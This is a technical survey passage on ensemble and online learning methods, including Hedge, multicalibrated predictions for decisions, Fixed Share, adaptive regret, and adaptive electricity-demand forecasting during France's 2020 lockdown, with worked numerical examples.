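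The first step is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare learning methods across all possible worlds. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, explains that, loosely speaking, there are as many prior distributions under which one method beats another as the reverse. If all sequences of yes-or-no outcomes are equally likely, every method errs half of the time on average, even one that always follows the expert with the worst record. But the methods' worst-case regrets differ. If the outcome is always 1, a method that follows the worse of the experts "always 0" and "always 1" errs in nearly every round, while the regret of Hedge stays within its bound. Wolpert also claims that Schurz's account favours a prior friendly to induction. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies this, and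 the proof for Hedge supports him because it uses no prior over sequences.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot but finds two limits in its second step. First, it needs the premise that science has been far more successful than its rivals, not just the most successful. Suppose meta-induction combines science with 1,000 other methods, and science's total logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is lower than each of theirs by 5. With η = 1, science has a weight of 13%, more than any rival, but the rivals together have 87% and can outweigh it. With a lead of 12, science would have more than 99%. Second, the argument justifies following science only for now. If another method starts to do much better, meta-induction will eventually switch to it.

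Leah Henderson also argues that the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction depends on an untenable approximation condition. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz agrees that this condition is too strong but replies that a much weaker one is enough. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* raises two further problems for the second step and lists open challenges to the first step, including non-convex losses, for which averaging predictions may not work.

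The most important objection to the theorem itself concerns the pool of methods. Arnold (2010) argues in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* that meta-induction no longer works against infinitely many methods. The threshold rules are one such infinite pool. Sterkenburg argues in a follow-up paper, *The Pool of Strategies* (2019), that even a finite pool is not enough for Schurz's purpose, because people keep proposing new methods and optimality has to cover the growing pool.

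Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools whose size grows less than exponentially with time. The Hedge bound shows why growth must be this slow, since the bound per round is √(ln N / 2T), which goes to zero only if ln N grows more slowly than T. If the pool has T² methods after T rounds, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.03. If the pool doubles every round, the bound stays at 0.59. The reply also covers some infinite pools, provided that the number of groups of methods with the same predictions grows less than linearly with time. This answers the objection for pools that grow slowly, but the threshold example shows that no reply could answer it for every infinite pool.

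A builder faces the same question whenever a new model becomes available. One solution is to reserve some weight for later models, for example by giving the k-th model a starting weight of 1/(k(k+1)). The first K of these weights add up to 1 − 1/(K+1), so some weight is always left for later models. Until a model arrives, the method treats its predictions as identical to the ensemble's, so only its record since arrival counts. With logarithmic loss, the regret relative to the k-th model since it arrived is then at most ln(k(k+1)). This bound is 4.7 for the tenth model, compared with 2.3 if the builder had known from the start that there would be exactly ten models and had given them equal weights. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights because they give the strongest guarantee that holds for every method in the pool, but a builder can use them only if the size of the pool has a known limit.

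## Carrying the decision guarantee over to arbitrary data sequences

Hedge can combine policies as well as predictors, and its total payoff then stays close to that of the best policy for any sequence of data. The batch ensembles for decisions offer two further advantages: they estimate their own payoffs reliably, and they can earn more than every given policy. Both advantages depend on predictions whose errors average to nearly zero on chosen events. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such predictions without assuming a distribution for the data. Globus Harris and colleagues suggest using these techniques to build similar ensembles when outcomes become known soon after each prediction.

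### Events that depend on the prediction

In each round t, the method sees the input x_t and announces a probability distribution over possible predictions. An opponent who knows this distribution chooses the outcome y_t, and the method then draws its prediction p_t. Predictions and outcomes are lists of d numbers, here between 0 and 1. An event E gives each combination of input and prediction a value, usually 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The bias on E in entry i is the absolute value of the expected sum, over all rounds, of

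E(x_t, p_t) · (p_{t,i} − y_{t,i}).

Divided by the number of rounds, this corresponds to the quantity that α limits in the batch setting.

An event such as "it is raining" depends only on the input. The event "the ensemble recommends action b" also depends on the prediction, because the ensemble chooses its action after seeing p_t. Events that depend on the prediction are harder to handle, because changing the prediction can change which events occur.

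Suppose the method predicts a single number, and the two events are "the prediction is at least 0.5" and "the prediction is below 0.5". If the method is deterministic, the opponent can choose 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it is below. Every prediction is then off by at least 0.5, too high in the first event and too low in the second. After 10,000 rounds, the sizes of the two biases add up to at least 5,000. To avoid this, the method has to draw its prediction at random.

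### Weights on the biases

For each event and each entry of the list, the algorithm keeps two running totals over the rounds when the event occurs. One adds up the errors p_{t,i} − y_{t,i} and grows when predictions are too high. The other adds up the same errors with the opposite sign and grows when predictions are too low. With 600 events and ten entries, the algorithm has to keep all 12,000 totals small.

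It does this by giving each total a weight, using a refinement of Hedge in which the largest biases get the most weight. The regret guarantee then says that

largest total ≤ sum over all rounds of the weighted average + regret,

where the weighted average in a round is taken over the amounts by which the totals change in that round. The algorithm therefore needs to control only one number per round. If it can keep the weighted average close to zero whatever the outcome, no bias can grow much larger than the regret. The refinement, by Chen, Luo and Wei, has a regret for each total that depends on how often its event occurs, so the guarantee is tighter for rare events.

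### A simulated game

In the example with two events, suppose that past predictions of at least 0.5 were too high, that those below 0.5 were too low, and that each of these biases has a weight of ½. The weighted average in the next round is then ½(p − y) if the prediction is at least 0.5, and ½(y − p) if it is below. For any single prediction, the opponent can make this at least 0.25. But if the method predicts 0.50 or 0.49 with equal probability, the expected value is

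½ · ½(0.50 − y) + ½ · ½(y − 0.49) = 0.0025.

The outcome y cancels out, so the opponent's choice makes no difference.

A suitable random prediction always exists. If the opponent had to reveal the outcome first, the method could copy it and make no error. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, some random prediction therefore does almost as well when the opponent chooses second.

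To find it, the algorithm simulates a game between an opponent and a forecaster in each round. Many times over, the opponent chooses an outcome using a low-regret method such as gradient descent, and the forecaster copies that outcome as its prediction. In the example, the opponent lowers its outcome after a prediction of at least 0.5 and raises it after one below 0.5, so its choices soon hover around 0.5. The algorithm then draws its real prediction at random from the simulated ones.

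The guarantee follows from the simulated opponent's regret. Because the forecaster copies every outcome, the weighted average is zero in each step, and the simulated opponent gains nothing. Its regret after k steps is of order √k, so no fixed outcome would have gained more than about √k in total against the same predictions. The real opponent must choose one outcome against a random draw from these predictions, so it can gain at most about √k/k = 1/√k. With t² steps in round t, this limit is about 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, these limits add up to about 9.8.

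Together, the weights and the simulated game ensure that the bias on each event, in each entry, is at most of order

L + √(n · L), where L = ln(d · number of events · T).

Here n is the expected number of rounds in which the event occurs. "Of order" means the bound omits a constant factor. The bound depends on the number of events only through its logarithm, but the computing time grows faster. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) uses the same bound as a starting point for users whose losses are not linear in the outcome.

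### Translating the black-box method

Globus Harris and colleagues mention the online version only briefly. The derivation below uses both sets of results but is not a theorem from either paper.

In each round, the ensemble draws a prediction p_t and takes the feasible action a(p_t) with the highest payoff under that prediction. It needs the same events as in the batch setting, each defined by one entry of a policy's action falling into one level. With five given policies, ten entries and ten levels, there are 500 events, plus another 100 for the ensemble's own action. The given policies may change from round to round, as long as their recommendations are available before the ensemble draws its prediction.

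If G is the largest possible error in the total predicted payoff of any of these policies, then

total payoff of the ensemble
≥ its total predicted payoff − G
≥ total predicted payoff of policy i − G
≥ total payoff of policy i − 2G.

These are the three steps of the batch proof, with totals over the rounds that actually occurred instead of averages under P.

The bias bound gives a value for G. With m levels, an entry differs from the middle of its level by at most 1/(2m), which contributes at most T/(2m) to the error. The rest comes from the biases on the m levels. They occur in T rounds altogether, and the sum of their bounds is largest when they are equally common. For all d entries, this gives

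G ≤ d · (mL + √(mTL) + T/(2m)),

where the first two terms omit the constant factor.

With 600 events, ten entries and 10,000 rounds, L is 17.9. A level that occurs 1,000 times has a bias bound of √(1,000 · 17.9) ≈ 134, or 152 with the extra L, which is 0.13 to 0.15 per occurrence before constants. The ensemble's regret, 2G, is then about 4 per round, where the highest possible payoff is 10. Reducing it to about 0.4 would take about ten million rounds, with about 72 levels.

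Little of this weakness comes from the opponent. Suppose all the data came from one fixed distribution, and the builder estimated the averages of ten entries on 600 events from 1,000 cases each. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would still give a margin of 0.08 at 95% confidence. In a longer 2023 version of the paper, Noarov and colleagues describe their rate as statistically optimal even for random data, up to lower-order terms.

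The levels cause much of the loss, and the online algorithm does not need them. Its events can take any value between 0 and 1, so the builder can set an event's value to an entry of the action. If a policy puts 30% of the money in an asset, the event for that asset has the value 0.3. Weighted this way, the errors add up to the error in the policy's predicted payoff, with no loss from rounding. This leaves only 60 events, ten for each given policy and ten for the ensemble.

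For a portfolio whose shares add up to 1, the regret bound is then about 0.28 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants. With ten levels, the rounding terms alone would come to 1.0, the top of that scale, so the bound would be uninformative.

### What the predictions add to Hedge

Even 0.28 looks poor compared with Hedge, which has an expected regret of at most 0.009 per round with five policies, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. Hedge is therefore the better choice for a builder who only wants to match the best given policy, and it is also much simpler.

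The predictions are useful when the ensemble should do well in particular situations. Noarov and colleagues consider choices such as routes, which are sets of road segments. For any chosen list of situations, they guarantee that the method does almost as well in each situation as the best fixed route for those rounds. A situation can depend on the input, the recommended route, or both, as in "it is raining and the route passes the coffee shop". Each situation needs one event for itself and one for its combination with each segment, so ten segments require 11 events per situation.

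Without these combinations, the batch method's claim about payoffs within each event failed. They also let the ensemble learn from a bad policy. In the two-action example, one policy always chooses the worse action. If the builder uses each of that policy's two recommendations as a situation, the ensemble has to do almost as well as "always a" in R1 and "always b" in R2. It therefore earns nearly as much as the batch ensemble that was consistent on R1 and R2 separately, whatever the order of the rounds, as long as payoffs in each region keep their earlier averages.

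Older methods can give similar guarantees, but their computing time grows with the number of possible actions, which is far too large when the actions are routes. Noarov and colleagues' algorithm works with the segments instead and uses an ordinary route planner to find the best route for each prediction.

One set of predictions can also serve many users. If each user has K actions and takes the best one according to the prediction, each has a swap regret of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Swap regret is the most a user could have gained by replacing each action, every time they took it, with some other fixed action. Users don't need their own learning method, but the forecaster has to know their payoffs in advance to define the events.

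### What the white-box method would need

In the online setting, the builder cannot correct the white-box method's models separately, because which model has the highest self-assessed payoff depends on all the predictions in that round. The algorithm therefore has to produce all k models' predictions together as one list of k·d numbers, whose target is the true outcome repeated k times.

Each event in the full set specifies a model, an entry of that model's action, the level of that entry, and which model the ensemble follows. With five models, ten entries and ten levels, there are 5 · 5 · 10 · 10 = 2,500 events and a list of 50 predictions. Each simulated step also requires solving five optimization problems instead of one.

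A more basic difficulty is that nothing requires these predictions to depend on the original models. In the batch setting, the corrections start from the models' own predictions and lower their squared error. The online algorithm could ignore the models' original predictions, make the same prediction for all five, and still meet every condition on the 2,500 events. The guarantee relative to the highest self-assessed payoff would still hold, but it would compare the ensemble only with itself.

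The builder would have to add a requirement that each corrected model be at least as accurate as the original. Noarov and colleagues give such a guarantee for predicted category probabilities in the 2023 version. A simpler option is to keep a single prediction, as in the black-box method, and add situations based on the original models, such as "model 3 originally had the highest self-assessed payoff". This gives up the comparison with the highest self-assessed payoff in each case, but it uses the models' predictions as well as their actions.

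### Computing time

The simulated game takes t² steps in round t, for a total of 334 million over the first 1,000 rounds. The events for the given policies depend only on the input, so the algorithm can evaluate them once per round. The ensemble's own events change with each simulated prediction, so the algorithm must solve the optimization problem again each time. If each solution takes a millisecond, round 1,000 alone takes 17 minutes, and the first 1,000 rounds take almost four days. The first 10,000 rounds would take more than ten years.

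The 2023 version gives a much faster method for events that never occur together, if the predictions belonging to each event form a convex set. This covers a single user with a short list of actions, because exactly one action is best for each prediction. It does not cover the ensemble, where 60 of the 600 events occur in every round, one for each entry of each policy's action.

The main text of the conference paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how far below the bounds the actual biases are. Smaller biases would not reduce the computing time, because the algorithm fixes the number of simulated steps in advance.

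### A faster algorithm with fewer conditions

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, separate the two parts of the algorithm so that the builder can replace either one. They describe each condition by a test function h, which returns a list of d numbers for each input and prediction. The error on this test is the expected sum over all rounds of

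h(x_t, p_t) · (y_t − p_t).

An event in one entry corresponds to two test functions, one for each sign.

In each round, any method with low regret chooses a weighted mixture h_t of the tests. A solver then finds a random prediction for which the expected value of h_t(x_t, p) · (y − p) is at most ε_t for every possible outcome y. This problem is called an expected variational inequality. The main result is that

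error on any test h ≤ regret relative to h + sum of all ε_t.

The proof takes a few lines. The solver keeps the total error on the chosen mixtures below the sum of the ε_t, and the regret limits how much the total error on any single test can exceed the total on the mixtures.

The algorithm of Noarov and colleagues is the special case that uses the simulated game as its solver. Farina and Perdomo replace it with a recent solver based on the ellipsoid method. The new solver's running time grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so round t takes time proportional to ln t instead of t². Over T rounds, the total falls from order T³ to about T·ln T. For the first 1,000 rounds, the sum of t² is about 334 million and the sum of ln t is about 5,900. The actual saving is smaller because each step of the new solver takes longer. Both totals also contain a factor that grows polynomially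 with the number of tests.

They also prove that this kind of solver is unavoidable, because any efficient method that keeps the errors small on all tests can be turned into an efficient solver for the corresponding inequalities.

Another result in the same paper reduces the number of tests. The derivation above estimated the payoff of every policy separately, but regret depends only on differences. For policy i, take the test π_i(x) − a(p), which is the difference between the policy's action and the ensemble's. In each round,

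(π_i(x) − a(p)) · y = (π_i(x) − a(p)) · (y − p) + (π_i(x) − a(p)) · p.

The last term is never positive, because a(p) is the best action under p. The left side, summed over all rounds, is the ensemble's regret relative to policy i, so this regret is at most the error on one test. Farina and Perdomo prove this for general rules that replace one action with another, of which following policy i instead of the ensemble is a simple case.

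Five policies therefore need only five tests. Two more, a(p) and −a(p), ensure that the ensemble's total self-assessed payoff is neither much too high nor much too low. For the portfolio, the values of all seven tests lie between −2 and 2. With Hedge choosing the mixtures, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most

4 · √(10,000 · ln 7 / 2) ≈ 395.

Adding 9.8 for the solver's errors gives 0.04 per round, with no unspecified constant. The table compares the bounds for five policies that each divide money among ten assets.

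| Method | Conditions | Regret per round over 10,000 rounds | Reliable self-assessed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of each entry | 600 events | more than 1 | no, the bound is too loose |
| Entries as event values | 60 events | 0.28, before constants | within 0.14, before constants |
| Differences between actions | 7 tests | 0.04 | within 0.04 |
| Hedge on the policies | none | 0.009 | no |

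Seven tests give a weaker guarantee than the larger sets of events. They make the ensemble's estimate of its own payoff correct over the whole sequence, but not necessarily over just the rainy rounds or just the rounds when it recommends a particular asset. A builder can add tests for the situations that matter, and the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tests. With 700 tests instead of seven, it would rise from 0.04 to 0.07.

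The reduction also works with infinitely many tests, such as all polynomials in the input and the prediction up to a certain degree with bounded coefficients, so the builder doesn't have to list groups of inputs one by one. A more refined method than Hedge gives a smaller bound when the data are easy to predict. Its bound for each test depends on the squared errors that actually occur, so if the errors are typically 0.1 instead of 1, the main term is ten times smaller.

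### What no algorithm can achieve

How fast errors can shrink depends on the standard the builder chooses. For a fixed list of tests, the total error grows with √T. A stricter standard requires predictions to be right on average at every predicted level within each group. The error is then the sum of the absolute errors over all levels, which is the usual measure of calibration error.

Noarov and colleagues achieve a total error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds when predicting a single number. With m levels, each occurring in about T/m rounds, the biases add up to about m · √(T/m) = √(mT), ignoring logarithms, and rounding adds about T/m. Both terms equal T^(2/3) when m = T^(1/3). For 10,000 rounds, this gives about 22 levels and an error of order 0.05 per round. The best earlier bound was of order T^(3/4), or 0.1 per round for the same number of rounds.

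Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that no method can reach √T under this stricter standard. For lists of d numbers, they achieve a rate of T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which they describe as optimal. With ten entries and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.46 per round, compared with 0.01 for √T, and halving the 0.46 would take 4,096 times as many rounds. Faster computers or better solvers cannot improve this rate. An ensemble for decisions with many entries therefore has to use conditions chosen for those decisions, because predictions calibrated in every respect would take far too long to learn.

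### Predictors that exchange forecasts

So far, the ensemble has combined finished recommendations. Predictors that use different information can do better by responding to one another.

Suppose two parties each see a different fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and have to predict the average of the two. Using only its own coin, each party's best forecast is half its coin plus 0.25, which is always off by 0.25, for a mean squared error of 0.0625. Averaging the two forecasts halves this error to 0.03125. But if the first party announces its forecast, the second can work out the first coin from it and predict the average exactly.

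Under Aumann's agreement theorem, two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. Noarov and colleagues report that Collina and colleagues used their algorithm in 2024 to build practical agreement protocols that generalize this theorem. In 2025, Collina and colleagues developed collaborative protocols in which the parties' final forecasts are at least nearly as good as a joint benchmark, a set of rules that use both parties' information. Like the others in this setting, this guarantee requires no assumption about the data's distribution.

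In each round, the parties take turns announcing and revising their forecasts until they nearly agree, and then they learn the outcome. They never have to share their inputs. This could help two hospitals that are not allowed to exchange patient records, or a doctor and a model that analyze a case differently.

A short calculation shows how they can compete with a rule that neither of them could compute alone. Let p be the final forecast, and let the benchmark be f = f_A + f_B, where f_A uses only the first party's information and f_B only the second's. In each round,

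(y − f)² − (y − p)² = (p − f)² + 2(y − p) · (p − f).

The first term on the right is never negative. The second term nearly vanishes if the errors y − p add up to nearly zero over all rounds, whether multiplied by p, by f_A or by f_B. The total squared error of p is then at most slightly larger than that of f. The first party can check and correct the errors related to f_A using only its own information, and the second can do the same for f_B. They have to agree because both conditions must hold for the same forecast.

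The benchmark cannot include every rule that uses both parties' information. Suppose each party sees one of two fair coin flips, and the outcome is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Seeing one flip doesn't help predict the outcome, so both parties forecast 0.5, agree at once and have a squared error of 0.25 in every round. Neither can infer the other's flip from these forecasts, although someone who saw both flips would make no errors.

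## Data that keep changing, and outcomes that arrive late or not at all

In the earlier camera example, where all the night images came after the daytime ones, Hedge had low regret although it relied mostly on the wrong system for hundreds of images. A method can have no regret without adapting to a shift at all. In the two-action example, suppose 1,000 rounds come from P, where action a earns 0.6 on average and b earns 0.5. The next 1,000 come from Q, where a earns 0.44 and b still earns 0.5. Always choosing a earns 1,040 in total, and always choosing b earns 1,000. A method that always chooses a therefore has no regret, because a is the better fixed choice, although switching to b halfway would have earned 1,100.

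Hedge nearly makes this mistake. With the learning rate set for 2,000 rounds, a has more than 99% of the weight by the time the shift occurs. In the second phase, b makes up only 60 of the 100 points it was behind, so a still has 89% of the weight at the end. Hedge earns about 1,029 points. This is 11 fewer than always choosing a would earn, a gap well within Hedge's regret bound of 26.

### Following a changing best expert

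Fixed Share, a method that Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, adds one step to Hedge. After each outcome, it updates the weights as Hedge does, which gives expert i a weight v_i. It then takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the N experts:

new weight of expert i = (1 − α) · v_i + α/N.

No weight can fall below α/N, so an expert that becomes useful late in the sequence can recover quickly.

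Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, compare the method with any sequence of experts that switches m times. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret relative to that sequence is at most

B/η + ηT/8, where B = ln N + m · ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − m) · ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first part of B accounts for finding the first expert, as in Hedge. Each switch adds ln(N/α), because the new expert may have to start from the minimum weight. The last part accounts for giving away a share of the weight in all the other rounds. With the best learning rate η, the bound is √(TB/2).

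The example has two experts, 2,000 rounds and one switch. The best α is 1/1,999, which makes B about 10 and the bound about 100, more than the 60 that a perfectly timed switch would gain over always choosing a. If both phases are ten times longer, the bound rises to about 350 and the possible gain to 600. A builder who knows that payoffs always lie between 0.4 and 0.8 can multiply both bounds by 0.4, which lowers the bound for the shorter phases to about 40, below the possible gain of 60.

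With these settings, Fixed Share does better than its bound. It takes about 290 rounds after the shift to move half the weight to b, and earns roughly 1,075. In the camera example, it needs about 150 night images to give system B half the weight, while Hedge needs 670.

Hedge would give a similar guarantee if it treated every possible sequence of experts as a separate expert, but there are far too many sequences to keep a weight for each. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and five switches, there are about 5 · 10²³. Hedge's bound would be 522 in that case, while Fixed Share has a bound of 533 and keeps only ten weights.

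The builder has to choose α and η without knowing how often the best expert will change. Without that knowledge, the best bound that follows from earlier analyses of Fixed Share grows in proportion to m instead of √m, according to *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015). The paper gives another method that avoids this faster growth.

Bounds that allow for switching are much smaller for some losses. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes bounds of order m · ln(T/m) for losses such as squared error, where averaging forecasts has an extra advantage. For two forecasters whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, the term ηT/8 disappears and η can be ½. The bound for one switch is 2B, or about 20 over 2,000 rounds and 25 over 20,000. The payoffs of decisions are linear in the outcomes, so they lack this advantage.

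### A guarantee for every interval

Another way to rule out long failures is to limit regret on every interval of time. This adaptive regret compares the method with the expert that was best during that interval. If Fixed Share is tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound its regret on each of them by

√( (τ/2) · ln(e·N·τ) ).

With two experts, this is 66 for intervals of 1,000 rounds and 233 for intervals of 10,000. Much as before, the first figure is slightly more than the 60 that switching can gain in a short phase, but the second is well below the 600 it can gain in a long one.

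*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) explains that a bound for every interval also gives a bound for sequences with few switches, because one can add up the bounds for the separate phases. The reverse does not always hold.

A guarantee tuned for intervals of 10,000 rounds provides little assurance during a disturbance that lasts 100. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, therefore seek low regret on intervals of all lengths at once. Their method divides time into blocks of 1 round, again into blocks of 2, again into blocks of 4, and so on, and runs a separate copy of an ordinary online method on each block. Ten copies are active at round 1,000 and twenty at round 1,000,000. In each round, the method follows one active copy, drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight. Copies that outperform the overall method gain weight,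 and each copy disappears at the end of its block.

The copy on a short block uses only recent data, so it can react quickly. The copy on a long block reacts more slowly but uses more data. Any interval can be split into blocks whose lengths shrink rapidly towards its two ends, and the regrets on these blocks add up to only a few times the largest of them. The total regret on an interval of length τ is therefore of order √τ, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of time.

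The constants make this guarantee weak in practice. One term in the bound is 40 · log(s + 1) · √τ, where s is the last round of the interval. For two experts, the bound becomes smaller than the length of the interval only after hundreds of thousands of rounds, so until then even a method that was wrong every time would satisfy it.

Daniely and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee if it observes only the payoff of the action it took. An action that was bad for a long time may become the best one for a short period, and a method can detect this only by trying the action often, which lowers its payoff while the action is still bad. A driver who learns the travel time only on the chosen route has this problem.

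### How much of the past to use

All these methods have to balance noise against stale data. Suppose the builder estimates the current average payoff of an action from its last n payoffs. If single payoffs vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, the noise contributes σ²/n to the mean squared error. If the true average changes by δ per round in the same direction, the estimate lags behind by about δn/2. Together,

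mean squared error ≈ σ²/n + (δn/2)²,

which is smallest at n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3).

With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.0001, the best window is 200 rounds. At this speed, the average payoff of a would take 1,600 rounds to fall from 0.6 to 0.44.

| Window | Error from noise | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 200 rounds | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 rounds | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

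If the average changes ten times as fast, the best window shrinks to 43 rounds, and even with that window the combined error rises to 0.037.

After a sudden shift, the delay grows with the length of the window. In the two-action example, the estimate for action a falls below 0.5 once more than 62.5% of the payoffs in the window come from Q, which takes about 125 rounds with a window of 200. An average over the whole past would still be 0.52 after 1,000 rounds of Q. Since the builder rarely knows the speed or timing of a shift, it makes sense to run several windows at once and use the data to choose between them.

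### Choosing the window for a deep network

*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to classifiers trained continually on new data. In each round, the classifier makes predictions for a batch of inputs, and the correct labels arrive afterward. The method, AWE, works with any network and any update procedure.

AWE keeps several copies of the network, which start training at different times. Each copy is assigned to a block of time, and the blocks differ in length, as in the method of Daniely and colleagues, but AWE adds a second set of blocks shifted by half a block. If the distribution last changed 40 rounds ago, at least one active copy has trained on ten or more rounds of data, all from after the change. The number of active copies grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

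To find out which copy is currently best, AWE sets aside part of each labelled batch for testing. For each copy, it compares the accuracy on the most recent batch with the accuracy on the last two batches together. If the difference is small enough to be noise, it compares the last two with the last four, and so on. When a difference is too large, it stops and uses the accuracy from the shorter window. AWE therefore uses many test cases when the data are stable and leaves out misleading old ones after a shift.

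Finally, AWE combines the copies' outputs, weighted by their estimated accuracy, and uses the combination or the best single copy, whichever has the higher estimated accuracy. If the distribution has been stable for r rounds with m test cases each, AWE's accuracy in the current round is at most order 1/√(mr) below the best available option's. With 100 test cases per round and 25 stable rounds, that is 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Unlike a regret bound, this bound applies to a single round, so earlier successes cannot offset a current failure. All the copies may still be inaccurate, since their accuracy depends on the network and its training.

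The constants in the stopping rule are also large. With 100 rounds and δ = 0.05, the permitted difference falls below 1 only after about 2,400 test cases. Until then, the window would keep growing even if accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%. A builder who wants faster reactions needs a stricter rule than the one in the proof.

Baby and colleagues tested AWE on three datasets that changed naturally over time, using five existing training procedures. The table shows results for two of the procedures: ordinary fine-tuning and CORAL, which is designed to make the features of data from different sources more similar. Each number is the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same procedure without AWE.

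| Training procedure and added method | Satellite images | News headlines | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with Daniely and colleagues' method | −3.71 | +0.71 | −3.95 |
| Fine-tuning, with AWE | +1.83 | +0.72 | +0.56 |
| CORAL, with Daniely and colleagues' method | −2.98 | +0.18 | −1.16 |
| CORAL, with AWE | +3.24 | +1.10 | +1.67 |

AWE improved average accuracy in all 15 combinations of dataset and procedure, by a modest 0.13 to 3.24 points. In most cases, it also did better than using blocks of a single length. The older method reduced accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations, probably in part because a copy that starts afresh has too little data to train a network well. AWE's accuracy sometimes dropped right after an abrupt change, when the latest test cases no longer resembled the next batch.

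### Electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown

The French lockdown of March 2020 severely tested combinations that adapt. The electricity company EDF normally forecasts national demand with an additive model, which adds up the effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and other factors. Before the lockdown, its forecasts were off by just over 1% on average. When businesses closed and people stayed at home, the error rose to almost 5% because the model kept predicting too much demand.

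Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They then tried several ways of adapting the models. One method used a Kalman filter, which updates its estimates after every observation, to rescale the effects in the model. A version of this method allowed an especially large change on the first day of the lockdown. Another method fine-tuned the whole model on recent data.

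A third model drew on data from Italy, where lockdown began a week before France's. It applied the changes in the Italian model's coefficients to the French model, scaled to French demand. On the first two days, the root mean squared error was 1,984 megawatts for this model, 2,674 for the best Kalman filter and 3,005 for the usual model. The third model later lost its advantage because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

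Obst and colleagues used an online method to combine up to 12 models, weighting each according to its past performance. When the lockdown began, each newly added model received a twelfth of the weight, and the older ones shared the rest in proportion to their previous weights. One of the new models treated every day as a Saturday. The table shows average percentage errors.

| Forecast | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
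|---|---|---|---|
| Usual additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the combination without the Saturday model did worse than the best Kalman filter. Most models overestimated demand, and a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest forecast. The Saturday model had the largest error of all, but it underestimated demand, so its errors offset those of the others. Adding it reduced the combination's typical error from 2,014 to 1,636 megawatts, compared with 1,902 for the best Kalman filter.

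The Saturday model also makes the test less convincing. Obst and colleagues added it because daily demand during the lockdown had come to resemble that of earlier Saturdays, which nobody could have seen in French data on the first day. They also used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, which made the errors smaller than they would have been in real use, though equally for all models. The second period is stronger evidence for adaptive weights because the combination beat every individual model, whether or not it included the Saturday model.

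### An opponent with limited choices

The online adversarial setting allows any sequence of data, which may be more cautious than a builder needs, while assuming a fixed distribution allows too little change. Appel and Kosoy (2025) study a setting between the two in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. The learner has a known list of models but does not know which one is correct. Each model gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every action. In each round, an opponent can choose any distribution from the correct model's set, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

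The benchmark is the highest average payoff that some action guarantees under a correct model. In the two-action example, suppose that under one model, region R2 always makes up between 50% and 90% of cases. Action a then guarantees 0.44 and b guarantees 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5. Under a second model, R2 makes up between 50% and 70% of cases, so a guarantees 0.52 and the benchmark rises to 0.52. If R2 stays below 70%, both models are correct, and a learner with low regret for every model earns nearly 0.52 per round in the long run without knowing the limit in advance. If R2 sometimes reaches 90%, the learner's guarantee falls to about 0.5.

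This benchmark is weaker than the best action in hindsight. Over the 2,000 rounds of the earlier sequence, it totals 1,000, while always choosing action a earns 1,040. But the learner needs to see only the results of its own actions, and each action can be a plan for many steps. For some problems with such plans, regret relative to the best plan in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a weaker benchmark is necessary.

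The algorithm simulates a betting market to find out which models are correct. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts when they fall outside the model's set. The algorithm chooses the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept contradicting a correct model, its bettor would grow richer without limit. Since total wealth is fixed, the forecasts must eventually agree with every correct model.

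A payoff forecast can agree with a correct model and still be unreliable. If the model gives only a lower bound of 0.7 on an action's payoff, and the true payoff is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 agrees with the model but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market's payoff forecasts are too high. With 95% probability, the forecasts then overestimate the learner's total payoff by at most about 411 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round. The learner can thus reliably assess its own payoff here too, without a fixed distribution.

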